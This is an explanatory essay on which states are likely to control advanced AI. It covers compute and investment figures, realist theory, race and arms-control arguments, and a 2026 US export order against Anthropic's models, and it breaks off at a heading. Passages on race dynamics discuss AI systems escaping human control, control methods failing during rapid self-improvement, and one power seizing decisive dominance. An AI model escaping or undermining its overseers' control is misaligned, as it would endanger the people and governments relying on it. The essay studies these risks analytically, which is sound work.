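# Which States Are Most Likely to Control Advanced AI, and Who Fears Whom

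## What it means for a state to control advanced AI

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change the balance of power between states, whether through weapons, hacking, faster science or economic growth. The term covers what various writers call transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Companies, rather than governments, build most of the leading systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, credits industry with more than 90% of the notable models of 2025. Most of the firms behind frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are American or Chinese. A government that wants to control advanced AI therefore has to do so through private firms or in spite of them, and some governments are much better placed to do this than others.

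The main physical input is compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown roughly 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP, in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

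A state can use a frontier model without controlling it. A ministry that subscribes to a foreign model can lose it whenever the company or its government decides to cut off access. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare this to air power: a country that buys fighters it cannot design or build depends on the seller, and a country that flies from someone else's airfield can lose the use of it. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They would measure it as the fraction of a nation's computing power that comes from its own sources, with a matching fraction for frontier models. This measure is useful to a defence ministry worried about its suppliers but less useful for ranking states, because a country whose only computing power was one small domestically owned data centre would score a perfect 1 on compute.

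Ranking states by their control of advanced AI requires looking at the most powerful systems anywhere and how large a lead they give. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other actor. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.) People disagree about whether AI could produce such a lead, and Clancy and Naugle offer a hypothesis on each side. They note that a fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would fare well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. If generations of AI work the same way, a state that is far enough ahead would not need to match its rivals in numbers. But they also hypothesise that AI capabilities will grow along an S-shaped curve, levelling off as skilled labour, electricity and water run short, which would give other states time to catch up.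 Even without a decisive lead, advanced AI could shift the balance of power, and several states would then each control some of the technology.

### Five kinds of hold

A state can have power over AI in five ways: its firms can build the system, it can command those firms, it can house the machines, it can supply a part that nobody else can make, or it can have the means to stop others. These are easy to confuse when ranking countries, which matters because only commanding the firms amounts to control by itself.

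Building advanced AI is the most visible form of control. A state whose firms build the leading model has legal reach over their executives, bank accounts and exports. But in *AI supply chain country report*, a University of Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, Liu and Turobov (2026) warn that a firm's headquarters does not by itself establish government ownership or control. They record where firms are based separately from where production happens, and the two patterns differ considerably. They count positions in the AI supply chain, each of which is one input, such as chip design or data-centre capacity, that a country's firms or territory provide. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. Vietnamese firms have one position, while Vietnam's territory has four, including the assembly and testing of chips.

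Command is a state's ability to make an AI developer do, or stop doing, what the state wants. It is hard to observe except when the two disagree, because a firm's cooperation doesn't show who would prevail if the firm wanted something different. Command comes in degrees. A purchase contract gives a state a little, a licence that the government can withdraw gives more, and officials with the legal power and the technical staff to run the lab themselves would have nearly all of it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats control of AI infrastructure as the operational ability to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act. A minister who can sign an order but cannot tell whether the lab carried it out lacks that ability. Owning the machines outright would be another way to gain command, but governments have been moving away from it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found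 that the share of AI supercomputers held by governments and academia was shrinking.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls AI, what values it contains and how people use it. A host can cut the power, send in inspectors or, at the limit, seize the building, but it is less clear what it would gain from a seizure. The owner may keep copies of the model elsewhere, the engineers may live abroad, and the replacement chips come from somebody else. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes the general point that judging sovereignty by where data is stored can overestimate actual control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains.

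Chokepoints are steps in a supply chain that few firms or countries can perform and that others cannot do without. The clearest example in AI is chip fabrication, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, comes mainly from two South Korean firms and one American one. Suppliers like these can slow a project by refusing to sell to it, but this does not give them control of it. The effect is also delayed, because chips already delivered keep running.

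A state can try to stop others from getting advanced AI through export controls (government limits on selling or giving technology to foreigners), sabotage or air strikes. Clancy and Naugle list AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers as possible targets for an adversary. Many of these risks were still notional when they began their work in January 2026, but by the time they finished, Iran had targeted data centres with drones. A state that has only these means may keep advanced AI from others for a while without ever having any itself.

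### The calculation behind a ranking

To rank states by all this, one has to ask how likely each of them is to end up in control. Written out, the calculation is short:

*Chance that a state controls advanced AI = Σ (p × c) + t*

The sum runs over every AI project in the world. For each project, *p* is the chance that it is the first to reach a decisive system and keeps hold of it, and *c* is the chance that the state commands the project if that happens. The last term, *t*, is the chance that the state takes a decisive system from someone else by theft or force. If a lab gets there first and then loses the system to foreign spies, that outcome counts toward the *t* of the spies' state and not the lab's *p*, so no outcome is counted twice.

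Three hypothetical states, with invented probabilities, illustrate the arithmetic. State A is home to several leading labs, which together have a 60% chance of developing advanced AI first and keeping control of it. State B's labs have a 20% chance. State C has no significant lab, but it has a capable intelligence service and many missiles.

| Invented example | Labs are first and keep hold | State commands them | Theft or force | Chance of control | Same, if A's command is only 30% |
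|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 60% | 70% | 1% | 43% | 19% |
| State B | 20% | 90% | 4% | 22% | 22% |
| State C | 0% | – | 3% | 3% | 3% |

At first, A is almost twice as likely as B to control advanced AI. Then A's command over its firms weakens from 70% to 30%, while the quality of its labs does not change. A's chance of control falls to 19%, and B moves into first place even though its labs are only a third as likely as A's to win. B overtakes A once A's command drops below 35%, although advanced AI is still much more likely to appear in A than anywhere else.

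A's government might respond by taking over the labs. Suppose the takeover raises its command to 90% but also drives away staff and slows the work, so that 20 percentage points of the labs' chance pass to B's labs. A's chance of control nearly doubles, from 19% to 37%, and B's rises to 40%. So *p* and *c* are not independent, because a government that seeks more command may slow its labs. The size of that slowdown seems to merit more attention than it usually gets, since it could decide whether a takeover helps or hurts.

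The remaining kinds of hold affect the same terms. A government that hosts a foreign project gets a small *c* over it, or a larger *t*. A chokepoint supplier can lower one project's *p* and so raise the relative chances of another. Bombing a rival's data centres lowers the rival's *p*, but the lost probability goes to other projects or to nobody, so the bomber gains little unless it has its own project or a way to steal one.

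In the first version of the example, the three states' chances of control add up to 68%. Of the remaining 32 points, 20 cover cases where a lab wins and no government commands it, so a company holds the power. The other 12 cover cases where the system escapes human control altogether, or where nobody gets a decisive lead, perhaps because several projects arrive together or the technology levels off. When A's command drops to 30%, the company's share grows to 44 points, making company control more likely than control by any one of the three states.

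### The cross-country figures

Nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *t* directly. Almost all the published statistics are proxies for *p*, since a country with more chips, power, models and money probably has a better chance of hosting the winning project. None of them is evidence of whether the country's government would command that project.

The broadest source on compute is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts the chips by corporate owner instead. For electricity, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) compiles an inventory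 of 9,946 data centres from public documents, identifies those that serve AI and adds documented expansion plans. Stanford HAI counts models and data centres. The investment figures for 2024 come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). For 2025, the American figure comes from Stanford HAI and the Chinese figure from *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary.

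| Measure | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% together | Epoch AI |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | over 70% (five firms) | just over 5% | about a quarter, some of it American | Epoch AI |
| AI data-centre power, 2024 | 9.2 GW | – | 4.6 GW, China included | Xie and colleagues |
| AI data-centre power, documented plans for 2030 | 35.3 GW | 2.5 GW | Britain 1.4 GW | Xie and colleagues |
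| Data centres of all kinds, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Germany 529, Britain 523 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada and France 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1bn | $9.3bn | Britain $4.5bn | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | – | Stanford HAI; Heffernan |

The two compute rows look alike for the United States, but location determines what a government could inspect, unplug or seize, while ownership determines whom it would have to compel. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, which leaves fewer owners to compel. By Epoch AI's count, the five biggest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) went from 63% of the world's compute in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

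Chips can also be counted by who uses them, as well as by where they are or who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The median estimate is that OpenAI rented about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is probably more than Chinese companies' total recorded holdings. If a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chip counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

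Chinese figures are almost certainly too low. The ownership row leaves out smuggled chips, which may be roughly a third of China's total, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates at two-fifths of that total. The power rows depend on what operators, utilities and governments disclose, and China discloses little. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, labelled its Chinese numbers lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacked information.

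ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute, including smuggled and rented chips. Two writers working separately both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure they trust only to within an order of magnitude. That is about 16% of Stanford HAI's world stock of 17.1 million, three times the share in the ownership row. The comparison is rough because the estimates may not refer to the same date. Even if ChinaTalk's figure were doubled, China would have less than half of what the five American companies own.

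The 2030 row has a different weakness, which is that it covers only disclosed projects. For the end of 2024, Xie and colleagues' inventory gives 13.8 GW worldwide, close to the separate estimate of about 13.5 GW from chip sales in the Stanford report. But the chip-sales estimate had already reached 29.6 GW a year later, while the documented plans add up to only 48.5 GW for 2030. The build-out may be about to slow sharply, but more plausibly, developers have not yet announced much of what they will build. The row therefore favors countries where developers disclose early.

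With those corrections, the United States ranks first in every row. China ranks second in every row that lists it separately, except the count of data centres, where Germany and Britain also rank above it. Stanford HAI cautions that this count ignores size, computing capacity and use. The size of the American lead varies. It is 1.7 to 1 in notable models, about 7 to 1 in compute received, 14 to 1 in documented power plans and 23 to 1 in private investment, while independent assessments of the models themselves put China only months behind.

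Some of these ratios are more reliable than others. Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand and count each model for every country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution, so some count twice. The private investment figures leave out the Chinese state's guidance funds, as Heffernan points out. Heffernan also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that in 2026 the American giants will have capital spending of $764 billion and the Chinese ones about $102 billion. That ratio is between 7 and 8 to 1, close to the compute ratio, and capital spending buys the chips. So 7 to 1 looks like the most reasonable single figure for the recorded gap in resources, with the true gap somewhat smaller because Chinese resources are undercounted. The gap has been widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly data, puts the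 American share of new compute at 60 to 63% in 2022–2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Below China, the ranking depends on the measure. Britain is third on documented power plans, and South Korea is third on notable models. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom ChinaTalk interviewed, puts Singapore third and Malaysia fourth among importers of AI chips, relative to the size of their economies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who rank countries by how profitable a new data centre would be, put the United Arab Emirates at the top alongside the United States. The sources also disagree about existing capacity. Xie and colleagues name South Korea with the United States and China as the core of the world's AI electricity use in 2024, whereas Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list it among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration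 of AI chips in operation. Taiwan appears in none of the rows, although TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips on which every row depends.

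## Why realists rank states by capability, and what critics answer

The figures above cover what states have, such as chips, electricity, money and models, but not what any government would do with advanced AI. Realists, one of the main schools of international relations, think capability is the right place to start. They explain a state's behavior by its relative power and its need to survive with no authority above it.

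### The argument from anarchy

The modern version of realism owes most to the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who built it on two premises. No authority stands above states, a condition realists call anarchy, and states want to survive. A state under attack has no police to call, which John Mearsheimer, another leading realist, calls the "911 problem" in a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*. Each state therefore has to provide for its own defence, and Waltz concludes that "security is the highest end" (quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare). For Waltz, states want power because it keeps them safe. He writes in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, treated power as an end in itself.

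Mearsheimer thinks Waltz's two premises are too few. If all states wanted only to survive, none would have a reason to attack or to be afraid. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist Randall Schweller, who says that security would be meaningless in a world that had never experienced crime. To explain fear, Mearsheimer adds the premise that no state can be certain what another intends, especially years from now. He also assumes that every state has some offensive military capability and that states act rationally, though Waltz rejects the assumption of rationality. If all five premises hold, a prudent government looks at what its neighbours could do to it, because it can't know what they will want to do. *The Wilson Quarterly*, summarising a later essay by Waltz in *The Relevance of Realism*, quotes his warning that a state cannot be sure "today's friend will not be tomorrow's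 enemy".

Realists disagree about how much power is enough. *The Best Defense*, a review in *The National Interest* of Mearsheimer's main book, calls the two camps satisficers and maximisers. Defensive realists, the satisficers, expect states to compete until they feel reasonably secure. Reaching for more tends to backfire. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) quotes Waltz's explanation that the excessive accumulation of power "elicits the opposition of others". Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer expect states to keep competing until they dominate their surroundings. A defensive realist might expect the United States, with roughly seven times China's recorded AI resources, to feel safe enough to accept some limits, while an offensive realist would expect it to keep seeking more power. But if a decisive strategic advantage is possible, the two camps give nearly the same advice,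 because second place would not be safe.

When the interviewer asked Mearsheimer about al-Qaeda, he replied that structural realism has no room for non-state actors and that adding them would water it down. This gap matters a good deal for AI because companies build most frontier models. A realist who ranks states by capability in effect assumes that every government fully commands the labs on its soil. In the previous section's invented example, State A fell behind State B when its command of its labs weakened, but a realist counting laboratories and chips would have noticed no change.

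### Why the strongest state need not be the most feared

Stephen Walt, who studied under Waltz, argues that states combine against whichever state threatens them most, even if another is more powerful. In this theory, the balance of threat, the threat a state poses depends on its power, how near it is, whether its forces look designed for conquest, and whether its leaders seem to want to overturn the existing order. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), an interview with the *Fletcher Security Review*, Walt explains how he arrived at the theory. He wanted to understand why Germany, France, Japan and Britain sided with the United States in the Cold War although it was the strongest power, while the Soviet Union, which had the smaller economy, mostly attracted weak allies. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was close to the countries choosing sides and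 so threatened them more.

States balance when they join others against the strongest or most threatening state, and bandwagon when they side with it. A state can also balance alone by building up its forces and economy, which McCallion (2024) calls internal balancing in *Grand Strategy*. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined against a threat more often than they sided with it. He thinks later cases fit too, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO against a Russia that is weaker than the Soviet Union was but looks more willing to take risks.

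Mearsheimer agrees that balancing is the normal response. He says American hawks have long believed the opposite. They feared that if Vietnam fell, the rest of Asia would line up behind Moscow, and in 2003 they expected Iran and North Korea to give in after seeing what happened to Iraq. Both countries sped up their weapons programmes instead. But very weak states are more likely to bandwagon, according to the encyclopedia entry *Balance of threat*, and several East European governments lined up with Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

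Whether states bandwagon with the leader or balance against it affects how much a lead in AI is worth. Schweller describes a bandwagoning world as one in which small local disturbances grow into large ones, and a balancing world as a set of separate, self-correcting balances. If other countries bandwagon with the AI leader, they bring it their chip factories, electricity and customers, and a modest lead grows. If they balance against it, some of its suppliers may stop selling to it.

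Walt's February 2024 ranking of the great powers put the United States first, China second and Russia "a distant third", with Japan and India as possible additions. The first two places match the AI figures, but Russia does not appear in the previous section's table, so the rankings by general power and AI capability differ from third place.

### What advanced AI adds

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz argued that changes in weaponry leave realism intact and that only a change in the international system itself would call for new thinking. Advanced AI could bring such a change. Realists say that no authority stands above states, but a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would become one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a move from anarchy to hierarchy.

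*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to work out how states would behave on the way to advanced AI. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and it concentrates on scenarios with fast progress. In these scenarios, AI systems eventually take over the main bottlenecks of AI research. From then on, a single factor drives every strategically important capability: how good a state's best AI is at improving AI. The leader's systems improve fastest because they are already the best, so its lead grows.

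An invented example shows how this could happen even if the rival never falls further behind in time. Suppose the leader's capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path six months later. At month 12 the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. At month 18 it is twice as capable, and shortly after month 23 it is nearly nine times as capable. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would stay 1.4 times ahead indefinitely. So a Chinese lag of some months could matter very little or a great deal, depending on whether AI research is speeding itself up.

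The leader then turns its lead into military power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an earlier survey of expert opinion by the same four authors, lists the forms some writers expect this power to take: large drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undermine mutually assured destruction, and automated industry that can produce all of this in quantity. The leading state could eventually disarm its opponents while suffering little harm itself.

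Since each superpower can foresee this, Amadori and colleagues expect them to race. They expect one of three outcomes: one superpower achieves permanent dominance, a state about to lose attacks first and starts a major war, or humans lose control of the AI, which could mean extinction.

Middle powers, meaning advanced or large economies other than the United States and China, do badly in all three. They lack the resources to compete. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding parts of the supply chain, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to replace those parts within a few years. The remaining strategy, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the wager to succeed, that superpower must develop advanced AI first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then respect its ally's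 sovereignty, although nobody could force it to. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones had been, the wager would succeed only about 41% of the time.

The Vassal's Wager is a form of bandwagoning. The same group's *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a balancing alternative, a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If an outsider crossed agreed limits, they would move together from export controls to sanctions and finally to economic isolation. The group admits that timing is critical, because a superpower that believes total victory is close may put up with isolation for a while.

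A post from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should help America in its race with China to build superintelligence, but bargain over the terms. The post expects American companies to build it under American jurisdiction, but considers the race open enough that Washington needs help. This seems better than backing America unconditionally, but an ally's bargaining power would last only as long as the race stayed close. The ally would also have to get something that America could not take back after winning, and it is hard to say what that would be.

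### The assumptions that carry the result

The Amadori model depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. *The three main doctrines* contrasts this view with the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one state prevail over the rest. Amadori and colleagues offer no detailed forecast for the case where progress plateaus before any state can prevail, but they point to dangers that would remain, including new weapons that could upset nuclear deterrence, mass unemployment that concentrates power, and manipulation of public opinion. They think democracies and middle powers would be especially exposed. After such a plateau, several states would hold comparable systems, and their ranking would depend more on how many chips each could run and what each did with them.

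Quick imitation would also weaken the result, but a large gap could remain. If the rival in the example above could copy the leader's advances after three months instead of six, the leader would still be nearly five times as capable shortly after month 23. The ratio would stay steady only if the copying delay shrank as fast as the doubling time. Stealing the finished model would shorten the delay enough, at least briefly, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

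A state could lead in AI and still be unable to disarm a nuclear rival, so military dominance is a separate assumption. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Realists already disagreed about whether nuclear weapons reduce rivalry between great powers. Walt recalls that Waltz and Robert Jervis thought deterrence was robust enough to do so, whereas Mearsheimer and Keir Lieber thought the competition had only shifted to a search for a usable first strike. Realists who agree with Waltz have more reason to doubt that any AI lead would be decisive.

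Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman organise their advice around this kind of uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They warn that debates about AI often rest on hidden assumptions. They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something more uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really determined to win at the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The Amadori model describes the worlds in which progress is fast and copying is hard, which are also where the order of states matters most.

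### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States would be wrong to race for superintelligence, even on the assumptions of those who want it to. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military superiority, and that states are informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. The United States could escape that danger only if its rivals hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win. If rivals hadn't noticed, there would be no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely given the scale of such a project. If rivals thought they might win, the contest would be so close that nobody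 would have time for safety.

The next problem is that a system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that methods of control are most likely to fail during very rapid improvement, which a decisive lead requires. Even an obedient system would concentrate power at home, because the company, official or agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman regard this problem of command as a threat to American democracy.

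They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are below, with their table read in the order that fits their text.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. So little trust is enough only because the payoff for winning alone is so low. If that payoff rose from 2 to 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other's restraint. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other did, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon,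 2025) is gloomier, concluding that incentives will favour acceleration until states find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) places the turning point similarly to the game above, arguing that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy.

The dispute is therefore largely about how good victory would be for the victor, and governments that disagree about the danger of losing control will see different payoffs from racing. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a cautious state could still race. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America does not. If Chinese success is as bad for America as extinction, a realist America builds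 it. An agreement that cut the Chinese chance to 5% would reverse the decision, provided that America could verify it.

In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AI development could improve strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to hope so, including that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and could be less prone than people to misjudge a rival. But those benefits come from having the technology, and it is less clear why states would have to race to get them.

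### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but their argument depends less than Katzke and Futerman's on a decisive advantage being possible. The first of their three risks is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. The second is war. AI capability is harder to measure than missile numbers, so two rivals might each believe they were ahead. A hidden cyberattack could leave one of them weaker than it knew. Even an unfounded fear that the other side was about to gain the means for a disarming strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

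Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres is an extreme step against something that looks harmless. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on governments not sharing the beliefs of those who advocate racing. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger to rise if it becomes evident that a rival's AI is rapidly improving itself.

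Loss of control is the third risk Rendall and colleagues raise, and the one they think scholars of international relations have most neglected. A race takes time and money away from safety research, makes cooperation on it harder, and rewards whoever is least careful. The best-known reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this requires China to stand by while America pulls ahead, and Washington to care enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. Aschenbrenner's argument holds for a leader that is comfortably ahead and willing to wait, but a government that treats every month as decisive will probably not think it has any lead to spare.

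This affects the ranking because a state's labs must also keep control of what they build. Suppose that cutting corners raises the labs' chance of being first from 60% to 70% but lowers their chance of keeping control if they win from 90% to 75%. The chance that they do both falls from 54% to 52.5%, so the state is slightly less likely to control advanced AI even though its labs are more likely to build it first.

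### Inventing the technology or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes a different part of the realist ranking. He argues that a country gains lasting power from a general-purpose technology such as electricity more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first. If he is right, states should be ranked by whether they have the engineers, firms and institutions to put AI to use, rather than by their frontier models.

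Recent evidence suggests that a state can lead in developing AI without leading in its use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) describes deployment as fairly independent of development. It cites a Microsoft report on the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, the United States came 24th, and the worldwide share was 16.3%. These figures support Ding only partly, because they measure how many people use AI at all, not what they accomplish with it, and because Singapore is too small to become a great power however well it adopts the technology.

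Katzke and Futerman accept that Ding's argument holds if AI improves gradually. Other states could then keep up by adopting and developing it themselves, and no state would gain a decisive military lead. But they argue that superintelligence might arrive too suddenly for diffusion to matter. Excellent technical colleges would do little to protect a country that needs ten years to reorganise its factories if a rival could disarm it in two.

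Diffusion does not necessarily make states more equal. A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In some runs the blocs converge, but in others the gap becomes irreversible, either because the best AI speeds up further AI progress or because widespread use earns money that pays for more investment. In the second case, Ding would be right that diffusion matters most, but one bloc could still end up far ahead of the others.

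### Whether realist talk creates the rivalry

Another objection is that realism helps produce the behaviour it describes. Mearsheimer's interviewer argued that offensive realism serves to "construct insecurity" by teaching states to assume the worst. The interviewer's main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who cut back the Soviet forces most suited to surprise attack and gradually convinced the West that he meant no harm. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its weakness reassured the West more than its signals did. He accepts that rivals sometimes cooperate, but he asked how a state could prove that its intentions were good and would stay good. He conceded that an answer would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

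Rendall and colleagues make a similar charge about AI. They argue that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened its controls on selling powerful chips to China. But if Americans keep announcing a race for global dominance, China may decide it has to join.

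A realist can answer that a clever rival would show restraint in public whatever its intentions. That is true, but it also means that no Chinese statement could count as reassurance, so the argument has to rest on what outsiders can check. Defensive realists have long hoped that states could show good faith by building only defensive weapons, but Mearsheimer objects that defensive and offensive weapons are hard to tell apart in practice. AI looks like an especially hard case, because the same data centre can serve office workers or train a system for cyberwar. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked before under those conditions. Their expectation about civilian AI is hard to reconcile with an industry in which the companies that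 train frontier models also sell them to the public.

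## The United States

The United States comes first in nearly every ranking because most of what advanced AI requires falls under one legal system. American companies lead in compute and notable models, and they can raise enormous sums. Investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were then preparing to go public.

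All of this makes an American lab more likely to reach advanced AI first, but it does not show whether the US government could command that lab. The best evidence on that question comes from two disputes with Anthropic in 2026. The government tried and failed to make the company permit something in February, but in June it got the company to stop something within hours.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

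On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. That evening, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

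The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses under export law to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce had used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order badly, because the order also covered Britons and Canadians and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim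 controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The law probably does not reach as far as the order did. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things an export rule might cover: a model's weights, its outputs, and any use of it. Weights are the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. They are the clearest case, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can legally count as exporting it. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types in a question, so a rule about weights would affect only the company's foreign staff. Dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technical information. Mere use of the running model, which is what the order restricted, is the hardest to call an export.

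The *Harvard Law Review* essay gives several reasons for doubt. In 2016 the department wrote that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules on foreigners inside the country leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer can, with patience, work back from it to the original. The government would probably reply that a rival could use distillation, putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training its own on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese labs doing this. But distillation is laborious in much the same way as reverse engineering, which the rules tolerate. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members thought existing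 law didn't cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What the government said, and what it got

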